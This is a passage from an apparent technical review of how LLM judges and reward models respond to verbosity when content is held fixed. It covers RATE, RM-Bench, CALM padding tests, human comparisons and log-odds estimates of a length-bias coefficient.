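With forced choices, unlike with scores, off-target differences pull a pooled estimate of c towards zero even when they average zero. A bias that varies between contents has the same effect.

### RATE's results for length

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models. The usual method, which compares the average scores of long and short answers, gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may come from the method of measurement. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with one from NCSOFT designed to reduce FsfairX's biases. The improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than with the usual method.

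In another test, the researchers measured the effect of length on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Length should make little difference to it. When they selected reviews so that the positive ones tended to be longer, the usual method's estimate of length's effect grew, and the single-rewrite estimate fell below zero. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

Some individual scores show why the estimates differ. For eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, Reber and colleagues list the reward model ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. In RATE's comparison, the longer version scores higher in five cases, and the average difference is only 0.002. One original, about the history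 of shooting games, has no capital letters. Lengthening it also corrected the capitals and raised its score by 0.038, but shortening that rewrite lowered the score by only 0.007.

Another example suggests a different explanation. GPT-4o expanded an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching from about 70 words to about 115, then condensed it to about 55. The three versions scored 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. Length seems to have helped if we compare the original with the expanded version, but to have hurt if we compare the two rewrites, as RATE does. But the final version is shorter and more direct than the original. If GPT-4o writes better when it condenses than when it expands, the rewriting error depends on the direction of the rewrite, and RATE underestimates the effect of length.

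The instruction for length also didn't specify whether GPT-4o could add or remove facts, only that it should make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". RATE's estimates for length may therefore partly reflect changes in information. An evaluator interested in verbosity alone should explicitly instruct the rewriter to keep the facts the same, then check whether it did.

### Checking that the content is unchanged

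The most direct check is to list the statements in each rendering and compare the lists. For the Moon overviews, the way they were constructed guarantees a match. For ordinary text, a person or a model has to extract the statements, and the result depends on what counts as a statement.

Wang and Reid used a more formal version for arithmetic. They represented each solution as a graph of its calculations, with links showing which results each step needed. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The terse solution is three equations (6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18), and the verbose one describes the same steps in sentences, so both have the same graph.

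But the sentences also describe the boy acquiring some toys and giving others away, which the equations do not. When Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder, the terse solutions became nearly useless, while the verbose ones still described what had happened. The advantage of the verbose solutions grew, with a median increase of 3.24 times across four sets of arithmetic problems. A check that two renderings match can therefore confirm only the kind of content it records.

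A language model can judge equivalence more flexibly, but it may treat terse and verbose texts differently. Wang and Reid used both a language model and a small statistical classifier based on the graphs. On one set of GSM8K rewrites, the classifier accepted 28.8 percent of the concise versions and 12.9 percent of the verbose ones. The language model's acceptance rate was 2 to 34 points higher for verbose versions than for concise ones. The estimated benefit of verbosity was three to four times as large with the classifier as with the language model.

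The same could happen to an estimate of c. A checker that is too lenient with long texts will accept some that add facts, which makes c too high. One that is too strict may keep only the mildest elaborations, so c would describe a weaker form of verbosity than the evaluator intended. It would help to report how many renderings of each kind the checker rejected.

People can also compare the two versions. Xu, Li and colleagues sampled 250 verbosity pairs from nine datasets and had three of six computer science graduate students rate each pair. The raters compared the altered answer with the original on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent:

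| Dimension | Mean rating | Standard deviation across pairs | Ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.01 | 0.42 | 2.4% |
| Logical coherence | 2.98 | 0.48 | 3.6% |
| Completeness | 2.96 | 0.51 | 4.7% |
| Overall quality | 2.94 | 0.55 | 6.3% |

None of the means differed significantly from 3. Because this could reflect a small sample, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a given size. They set that size at 0.30 in advance, and the test ruled out a difference that large on all four dimensions. For overall quality, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2.87 to 3.01, so any average difference in this sample was probably small.

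The researchers made both longer and shorter versions, but they report only one set of ratings for verbosity. If the sample contained equal numbers of both, and the longer versions averaged 3.2 and the shorter ones 2.8, the overall mean would be exactly 3, even though the longer versions were rated better. Separate averages would reveal such a difference. It is also unclear how a difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale compares with c, which is in log-odds.

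An evaluator could put the human check on the same scale as c by requiring people to choose which version gives more correct information. If 250 independent choices split about evenly, the standard error would be 0.13, so the check could detect a difference of about 0.3 but probably not one of 0.1. Asking about information is safer than asking which version people prefer, since people may share the judge's bias toward wordiness.

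The order of the two versions should be random, partly to expose careless raters. In a human check of formatting pairs for *Judging the Judges*, one volunteer chose the first response in all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, these choices showed no preference for either format, and the study excluded them.

### Using one language model to check another

Using a language model to check the pairs is somewhat circular, because the check relies on the model's ability to separate content from wording, which is the same ability the evaluator is testing in the judge. If both models are biased toward long, fluent text, the checker may approve a rewrite that has added a fact or dropped a qualification, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute the judge's response to verbosity.

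Agreement between two checkers is limited reassurance, because they may make the same mistakes. Wang and Reid's main checker, a Qwen model, agreed with Claude Sonnet on 88 percent of 5,562 GSM8K rewrites. But both models accepted most rewrites, so much of this agreement could be chance. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

A more informative test is to change the checker and see whether the final estimate changes. Wang and Reid replaced Qwen with Yi-1.5-9B, a model from another company, on three sets of non-arithmetic problems. The two checkers often disagreed about individual rewrites, with a score of only 0.29 on the same scale. Yet the estimated effect of verbosity had the same sign in all 24 comparisons and changed by less than one percentage point in 18 of them. Yi accepted more rewrites, but the increase was about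 the same for concise and verbose ones, so the difference between them barely changed.

The estimates from the natural pairs were less stable. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Qwen as the checker, the estimate for the DeepSeek models rose from 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the one for independently trained reasoning models stayed near zero. For models without special training in reasoning, the estimate went from +0.4 points, which was consistent with no effect, to −2.4 points, which suggested that longer solutions were less accurate.

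The evaluator can also make the checker's task easier than the judge's by asking it to list any statement that appears in only one of the two answers, rather than to judge whether they are equally good. People can verify this list by reading both texts. They can do this for a random sample that includes pairs the checker accepted, to estimate how many differences it missed and whether the missed statements were more often in the longer or the shorter answer.

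## What same-content comparisons have found

Xu and colleagues designed their paired Moon pools to estimate c. Most other researchers who have compared shorter and longer versions of an answer report simpler measures, such as how often a judge prefers the longer version or how often lengthening an answer changes the verdict. These rates show whether a judge favors or penalizes verbosity and, with some arithmetic, roughly how much. The direction differs between studies, mainly because the researchers added different kinds of text to different answers and tested different generations of judge.

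### Reward models and style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tests whether reward models, which score each answer separately, still give the better of two answers a higher score when the worse one has the more attractive style. The prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For the chat questions, GPT-4o created the worse answers by inserting factual errors, and people checked that the errors were there.

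Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's first version was detailed and formatted in markdown. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons:

| Better answer | Worse answer concise | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer detailed, with markdown |
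|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, with markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model scores the better answer higher. Skywork-Reward, one of the leading models among the nearly 40 tested, had an accuracy of only 46.6 percent on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. A model from the same series averaged 70.1 percent over the whole benchmark.

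The table has almost the structure of a paired rendering design. Suppose the better answer's quality adds g to the log-odds of a correct choice, and the more elaborate style adds c to the log-odds of choosing the answer that has it. The log-odds of a correct choice are then g − c in a hard comparison and g + c in the matching easy one, so half the difference is c. The benchmark reports accuracies rather than log-odds, and even with log-odds the calculation would not isolate verbosity, because the concise versions are summaries. In the chat questions, the better answers average 40 tokens when concise and 351 when detailed and plain. A summary that short has to leave out most of the facts, so a model may prefer the detailed answer partly for its content, even if that answer contains an error. The code answers shrink less, from 628 tokens to 503. Some of the hard comparisons are between a plain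 answer and a formatted one, which tests formatting more than length.

One example in the paper comes closer to holding content fixed. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

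Reward models are usually trained with a Bradley-Terry objective, which treats a difference in scores as a difference in log-odds. On that scale, the added clause raises the score by 0.19, enough to increase an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. This is small next to the c of 1.5 in the earlier examples, but it still puts the wrong answer ahead because the correct fact raised this model's score by only about 0.01. The harm a given c does depends on how strongly the model responds to quality.

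### Comparing models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had models and people judge the same pairs of answers. They tested length and four other features of chatbot writing: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o write a shorter and a longer answer to each, using RATE's double rewriting to limit changes in anything but length. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The models were four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

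The models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. If the same c applied to every pair, it would be ln(0.601 / 0.399), or 0.41. With only 100 questions, the standard error of the 60.1 percent figure could be as large as 5 percentage points, so the evidence for a general preference for length is not overwhelming. The models preferred the version with a list much more often, 89.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.1.

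Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice conflicted with the human majority, which they call miscalibration. People and a model can favor a feature equally often overall and still disagree on many pairs. If people chose the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs and a model chose it in 60, they would disagree on at least 10 pairs, and on about 50 if their choices were unrelated. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4 percent of the time, which is closer to what unrelated choices would produce than to close agreement. The LLM judges departed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

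Across the features, the reward models and people differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points in how often they chose the exaggerated version. Retraining the models on examples that penalised these features roughly halved the difference, to 10.0 points. On the same kind of pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. These averages combine length with the other features, so they do not show how much of the gap verbosity causes.

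It is also unclear how well the pairs kept content fixed. In the paper's sample pair on length, the ten-word short answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of regular exercise. The 41-word long answer adds jogging, cycling, resistance training, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A judge could prefer the long answer for this information or reject it for its heavy style. If the test pairs were similar, the 60.1 percent would combine the effects of extra facts, jargon and length.

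### Adding words and removing facts

*Judging the Judges* used two kinds of answer pairs to distinguish a preference for longer answers from a preference for more complete ones. In 50 pairs, the longer answer is Gemini 2.5 Flash's expansion of the shorter one, which was supposed to add no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer is a comprehensive answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 40 percent of its length, so the longer one contains facts that the shorter one lacks. The comprehensive answers averaged 485 words before they were cut.

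For the expansion pairs, the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it is 0 if wins are even or every verdict is a tie. For the truncation pairs, the score is how often the judge chose the complete answer. The study also repeated the tests with two more elaborate prompts. One required step-by-step analysis, and the other added a scoring rubric, showed each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

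| Judge | Expansion score, basic prompt | Expansion score, step by step | Expansion score, combined prompt | Truncation accuracy, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

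One summary passage in the paper says that all five judges prefer concise answers. That claim contradicts these scores and appears to be left over from the study's original, mistaken analysis.

An expansion score is a preference rate, and it converts to c only if the number of ties is known. Without ties, Llama's score of +0.44 would mean that 72 percent of verdicts favored the longer answer, and c would be ln(0.72 / 0.28), or 0.94. But the same score could come from 44 percent of verdicts for the longer answer, none for the shorter one and 56 percent ties. In that case, ignoring the ties would make the estimate of c infinite.

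The sample is also small. With 50 pairs, and assuming no ties, the standard error is about 0.13 for Llama and 0.14 for Claude. Llama clearly prefers longer answers, but Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. Unless many of its verdicts were ties, that difference could easily be chance.

The truncation pairs help interpret the expansion results. If the expansions really have the same content as the originals, a judge's log-odds of choosing the longer answer in an expansion pair reflect only the effect of verbosity. In a truncation pair, they reflect that effect plus the value of the missing facts. High truncation accuracy cannot separate the two, because a judge that always chose the longer text would score 1.00. A low expansion score is also ambiguous by itself, because a judge that ignored both length and content would score about zero.

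Claude and GPT-4o had no clear preference for the expansions but nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, so length alone cannot explain their truncation results. The paper concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, but this seems too strong given its numbers. The longer answer was about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one in both kinds of pair, so if only length mattered to Llama, it should have chosen the longer answer about equally often in both. It did so in 88 percent of truncation pairs and, if it declared no ties, 72 percent of expansion pairs. The difference in log-odds, 1.99 − 0.94 = 1.05, is a rough estimate of how much the missing content mattered.

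This comparison used only 25 truncation pairs, so 88 percent is 22 pairs. Truncation may also remove an answer's conclusion or end it abruptly, making it unusually obvious that the answer is worse. The complete answer always came first, but this probably made little difference because the same judges showed almost no position bias on identical answers.

In both kinds of pair, the longer answer was at least as informative as the shorter one. A harder test would make a worse answer longer, or a better answer longer and more tedious, so that verbosity and quality could have opposite effects on the verdict.

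### Padding the worse answer or the better one

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in CALM, a benchmark of 12 biases in LLM judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. Both were meant to be correct and complete, but one was clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer with relevant but redundant sentences. Each judge compared the two answers before and after this padding, and the robustness rate is how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

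The judge compares the padded and unpadded versions separately with the same opposing answer. The difference between the two log-odds is c, as the earlier comparison of each version of B with terse A showed. A robustness rate, however, counts only reversed verdicts. Padding the worse answer may move it ahead of the better one if the judge rewards padding, but if the judge penalizes padding, the worse answer falls further behind and nearly all verdicts stay the same. The judge would then score as robust even though it responds strongly to verbosity.

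In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated CALM's test in October 2026 with the same model and instructions. They also padded the better answer to check whether the judge penalised padding. One of their examples asks for the price of a pen, given the prices of a book and a magazine. Padding lengthened the better answer from 41 words to 79 without changing the calculation. They also randomised the order of the answers, because CALM's published data always put the better one first.

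Their LLM judges were two models from 2024 and five from 2026. The table gives each judge's accuracy and the number of verdicts per 100 that padding changed beyond the number that changed by chance:

| Judge | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded | Excess changes, worse padded | Excess changes, better padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 16 | 7 |
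| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1 | 17 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the worse answer was longer and rose by 9 when the better answer was longer. All five judges from 2026 penalized padding. When only the worse answer was padded, they changed 0 to 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance and became slightly more accurate. CALM's original test, which pads only the worse answer, would therefore have shown almost no bias. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 and lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points.

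Sending every unpadded prompt twice measures how often verdicts change by chance, and this rate is subtracted from the rate of change under padding. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed about 3 percent of its verdicts when an identical prompt was repeated. It changed the same percentage when the worse answer was padded, so the excess was zero. When the better answer was padded, it changed 13 percent, an excess of 10 percentage points.

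The correction can slightly understate an effect, because chance sometimes reverses a verdict that padding has already reversed. Suppose padding alone would change 20 percent of verdicts and chance independently changes 10 percent. In 2 percent of cases both changes occur and cancel out, so 18 + 8 = 26 percent of verdicts change. Subtracting the 10 percent for chance gives an excess of 16 percent instead of 20. Most of the judges here were consistent enough for the difference to be small.

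Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 per 100. When the better answer was padded, all five of the 2026 judges counted as biased, but neither of the 2024 judges did. GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as biased only when the worse answer was padded. The excess has no sign, so the direction of the bias has to be inferred from the accuracies or from the share of verdicts for the padded answer.

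The study does not estimate c, but its accuracies allow a rough calculation. If the better answer's advantage is g, the log-odds of a correct verdict are g + c when the better answer is padded and g − c when the worse one is. For GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracies of 0.75 and 0.98 correspond to log-odds of 1.10 and 3.89, so

c = (1.10 − 3.89) / 2 = −1.4.

The same calculation gives +1.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −0.3 for GPT-4o and between −0.9 and −1.6 for the other four judges. These numbers are approximate because the calculation treats g as the same for every question, and rounding an accuracy to 0.99 can alone shift the result by about 0.3. But they show that recent judges can penalize padding as strongly as GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards it.

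The two padding tests gave such different results because GPT-6.1 Sol was already right 94 percent of the time. Its bias against padding could correct at most 6 verdicts in 100 when the worse answer was longer, but could reverse up to 94 correct verdicts when the better answer was longer.

It is less certain whether these reversals are errors. The two answers to each question were supposed to be equally correct and complete, but one was clearer and therefore better. Redundant sentences make an answer less clear, so padding may have removed part of the advantage that the judge was supposed to reward. The judges also tended to reverse their verdicts on the same questions. After the better answer was padded, one 2026 judge reversed its verdict on 46 percent of the questions where another 2026 judge had done so, and on 10 percent of the questions where the other had not. Some of these questions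 may have been close calls, and some of the padding may have damaged the answer more than intended. Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human judgments of the rewritten answers, which could have helped separate these explanations.

The study mainly examined a different kind of judge, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These probabilities can show an effect even when no verdict reverses. When the better answer was padded, three of the eight models met the standard for bias. Among the verdicts that stayed the same, the probability of the padded answer still moved by more than 0.10 in 21 percent of cases. The study averages these changes in probability, but an evaluator could instead convert the probabilities to log-odds and calculate c for each question. Averaging changes in probability understates the effect when one answer is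 far ahead, since a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent is a change of only 0.01 in probability but 0.7 in log-odds.

### Why the direction varies

The kind of text added appears to matter a great deal. The expansions in *Judging the Judges* were meant to elaborate, and three of its five judges favoured them under every prompt. CALM's instructions were to add redundant text, which all the 2026 judges penalised. This fits the preliminary test by Xu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini always chose elaboration but penalised filler.

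There is similar evidence for Jev, a typed decision model released in September 2026. CALM's padding lowered its accuracy from 100 to 90 percent when the better answer was longer. But Lukassen and colleagues cite a separate study in which writing the worse answer more elaborately lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Jev therefore seems to penalise redundancy and reward elaboration, and a single coefficient for length would describe neither response.

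The judge's generation also matters, at least for redundancy. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 repeated-list test, GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred the longer answer and GPT-4 rarely did. In the 2026 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded redundancy, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and the newer judges penalised it. A plausible explanation is that newer models are better at detecting redundancy. The studies report only the verdicts, so they can't confirm this, and developers may also have trained newer models to avoid long-winded answers.

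It is less clear how judges' preference for elaboration has changed over time. In the fifteen-judge test by Xu and colleagues, the estimates of c were slightly above zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 and much higher for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that more capable models still favor elaboration, but less strongly, although the estimates depend on a prior and on only a few pools. A better test would give the same current judges an elaborated and a padded version of each answer.

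The prompt can also change the sign of a judge's score. On the expansion pairs in *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o scored −0.04 with the basic prompt and +0.26 when it had to analyse the answers step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 with the basic prompt, +0.06 with the step-by-step prompt and +0.14 with the combined prompt. The combined prompt's rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which a longer answer may appear to satisfy even if it adds nothing. So asking a judge to reason more carefully does not necessarily make it less sensitive to verbosity.

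CALM's prompt instructs the judge to ignore length but to consider depth and level of detail. The 2026 judges penalised padding despite the instruction to ignore length. They may have treated padding as a loss of clarity rather than a difference in length, or the instruction may have made them more likely to penalise long answers. Running the same pairs without the instruction would show whether it had any effect.

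### Near-zero scores on ordinary answers

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between difference in length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. This seems hard to reconcile with the results above, but the effects of quality and verbosity may have cancelled out in their data. They used 2,391 pairs of ordinary MT-Bench answers, and the two answers in each pair came from different chatbots and differed in content as well as length.

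Five of the judges also appear in *Judging the Judges*, so the two measures can be compared directly:

| Judge | Expansion score, same content | Correlation with length, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlations are too small to rank the judges, so it is not significant in itself that the judge with the highest expansion score has one of the smallest correlations and the judge with the lowest score has the largest of the five. If length and verdict were unrelated, a sample of 2,391 pairs would typically produce a correlation about 0.02 away from zero by chance. The correlations for all 21 judges were closer to zero than that, which is somewhat surprising even given that they judged the same answers.

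A modest bias toward longer answers should have been visible if nothing had offset it. A judge that chose the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, would have a correlation of about 0.2 if every pair had the same difference in length. Varying lengths and large differences in quality would weaken the correlation, but probably not to a few thousandths. Either length had almost no net effect on the judges under the prompt that Norman and colleagues used, or the quality of the longer answers offset the bias.

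Norman and colleagues recommend giving verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges with standard prompts for comparing answers, but they warn that other prompts and tasks may produce different results. Their data support the narrower conclusion that longer MT-Bench answers did not win noticeably more often. If an evaluator uses Llama 3.3-70B to compare two versions of a chatbot, and one has started to elaborate more, Llama's expansion score of +0.44 is more informative than its correlation of 0.0011.

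## When an effect of verbosity counts as bias

In the CALM padding tests, the accuracies of GPT-6.1 Sol implied a coefficient of about −1.4. Calling this a bias against verbosity assumes that the padded answers were as good as the originals, but a reader might find a 79-word answer about the price of a pen worse than a 41-word one. Extra wording can also help. A sentence that restates a technical point in everyday language adds no fact, but it may be the only part a beginner understands.

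More careful rewriting cannot remove this problem, because the difference in quality comes from the wording, which the two renderings are meant to vary. It can only correct accidental changes, such as a dropped qualification.

### Bias plus quality

Suppose the terse rendering of a content has quality θ and the verbose one has quality θ + q. The number q is positive if the extra wording helps the reader and negative if it gets in the way. With position bias removed, the log-odds that the verbose rendering wins are

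(θ + q) − θ + c(1 − 0) = c + q.

The paired design therefore identifies the total effect of verbosity on the verdict. An estimate of 1.5 could mean that c = 1.5 and q = 0, or that the judge is unbiased (c = 0) and the verbose version is better by 1.5 (q = 1.5). It could also mean that c = 2 and q = −0.5, in which case the judge's bias is larger than the estimate.

Comparisons between different contents don't separate c from q either, because the two still appear only as a sum. The evaluator has to justify setting q to zero or measure it separately.

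What a corrected ranking means depends on whether we subtract the total effect of verbosity or only the judge's bias. Suppose a terse answer has quality 1.4. A verbose answer would have quality 1 if written tersely, but its explanations add q = 0.6 and the judge's bias adds c = 0.9, so its apparent quality is 2.5. Subtracting the total effect of 1.5 leaves 1, which ranks the terse answer first. Subtracting only the bias leaves 1.6, which ranks the verbose answer first. The first ranking suits an editor who wants the best content and will rewrite the winning answer anyway. The second suits a company comparing chatbots whose answers people will read as they are.

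### Fixing the purpose in advance

One reply to the objection is to define quality so that wording cannot affect it. In the Moon pools, Xu and colleagues did this by counting true and false statements. Two renderings with the same statements then have the same quality, so q = 0 and the whole effect is bias. An explanation that helps a beginner still has value, but the evaluator did not set out to measure that kind of value.

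The judge has to know the purpose too. The Moon prompt's criterion for the better overview, "more accurate and complete," roughly matches the definition. If an evaluator asks only which answer is better and later defines quality as accuracy, a judge that rewarded clear explanation has answered a different question. The evaluator should also choose the definition before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise, they could easily label an unwelcome preference as bias and a welcome one as quality.

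This reply works less well for broader purposes. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that rates how useful an explanation would be to a non-expert. Style may legitimately matter there, and no list of statements can determine q.

### Using people as the standard

The other reply is to have people compare the same pairs. If people have no bias of their own, their log-odds of choosing the verbose version equal q, and subtracting q from the judge's log-odds gives c.

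Suppose a judge chooses the verbose version 82 percent of the time and people choose it 60 percent of the time. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.4, so the estimated bias is 1.1. If people instead chose the verbose version only 40 percent of the time, their log-odds would be −0.4 and the estimated bias would be 1.9. With 100 independent verdicts from the judge and 200 from people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.30, so the 95 percent interval in the first case is roughly 0.5 to 1.7.

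Subtracting the percentages instead would understate gaps near 100 percent. The gap between 97 and 90 percent is 7 points, but in log-odds it is 1.3, slightly larger than the gap between 82 and 60 percent.

The subtraction also assumes that a unit of log-odds means the same thing for people and the judge. If people agree with the judge about quality but choose less consistently, their log-odds will be closer to zero. An evaluator can check this with pairs that differ in a known way, such as one factual error. If the error changes people's log-odds by 1 and the judge's by 2, a human preference of 0.4 corresponds to 0.8 on the judge's scale. The estimated bias in the first example then falls from 1.1 to 0.7.

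A more basic assumption is that people's preferences are the right standard. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also perceived longer summaries as better. If people have a bias b, their log-odds are q + b, and the subtraction gives

(c + q) − (q + b) = c − b.

The 1.1 is the judge's bias relative to people's. If people's 0.4 consisted of a real benefit of 0.1 and a bias of 0.3, the judge's own bias would be 1.4. A judge with exactly the same bias as people would appear to have none by this measure.

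The result also depends on who is asked, because a beginner may want an explanation that an expert finds tedious. For some purposes, an evaluator could skip preferences and measure whether the extra wording helps readers understand, by showing each reader one version and then asking questions about it.

### A small human check of formatting

*Judging the Judges* used human preferences as the standard for markdown formatting rather than verbosity. Two annotators, the paper's author and a volunteer, each saw 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and chose the version they would prefer to read and use. One chose markdown 63 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, for an average of 57 percent.

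Four of the five judges chose markdown for 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. The paper concludes that these four are biased, which it defines as having "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose markdown for 53 percent, which was close to the annotators' rate.

The paper compares percentages, but its figures can also be compared in log-odds. In the table, each tie counts as half a choice for each version, which makes the annotators' log-odds 0.27.

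| Judge | Markdown | Prose | Tie | Log-odds for markdown | Difference from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 22 | 1 | 7 | 1.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 12 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Llama had the smallest percentage gap of the four biased judges, but most of the pairs where it did not choose markdown were ties. It chose the prose version only once.

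The sample is too small for precise estimates. One more verdict for prose would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's log-odds from 3.4 to 2.6. The 95 percent interval for the annotators runs from about 44 to 70 percent and does not account for differences between these two people and others. The annotators agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, about what independent choices would produce. Even if the true human rate were 70 percent, the gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be large.

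An average can also hide differences between topics. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. Claude chose markdown for every factual and mathematical question in the full set but had no overall preference in creative writing. According to the paper, judges may be responding to a real advantage in readability for technical answers. If people had the same pattern of preferences, much of Claude's apparent bias on technical questions would be a response to quality. Thirty pairs spread over five topics are too few to tell whether this is so.

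The human check covered only formatting. For the expansion pairs, the study assumed that an unbiased judge should declare a tie, which amounts to setting q to zero. Llama's +0.44 therefore measures the total effect of the expansions, some of which readers might have found useful.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges often prefer longer answers because those answers contain more information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is higher when a text is less predictable given the question, and find that it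 rises with word count.

They tested each part by changing the instructions to a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which also served as the judge. When they repeated an answer three times, its information mass stayed the same and it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, although their information mass was similar to the originals'. When the instructions asked for more or less detail without asking for worse answers, detailed answers did best and concise ones did worst.

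Hu and colleagues also had people judge some of these answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each type won against GPT-4's standard answers. The last column shows GPT-4's verdicts after a statistical correction for length.

| Type of answer | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

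Making an answer detailed rather than concise raises its log-odds of winning by 2.6 with human judges and 2.3 with GPT-4. By the human standard, GPT-4 did not favour detail too much and may have favoured it slightly too little. The correction reduced GPT-4's preference to 0.8, removing most of a preference that people shared. The same happened on SummEval and Nectar, where longer answers tended to be better.

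A longer answer that contains more relevant facts has different content, so an evaluator should not count its whole advantage as verbosity bias. But extra facts do not explain why GPT-4o-mini preferred elaboration that stated no new facts. Conditional entropy may count such elaboration as information, because a clause can be hard to predict without telling the reader anything. It can also count invented facts as information.

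Hu and colleagues count information mass as part of quality in their theory, but as a source of error in one of their examples. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 wrote a redundant answer of more than 500 words. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred this answer to a shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. Hu and colleagues explain that the extra length increased the information mass and artificially inflated the answer's perceived quality.

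Their definition of quality adds to the problem because it depends on the judge. They define quality as how effective a particular judge finds an answer, and they assume that the judge prefers the higher-quality answer. Under this definition, c is always zero and every preference is part of q, so only the comparison with people can show that a judge is biased.

### Two definitions of bias

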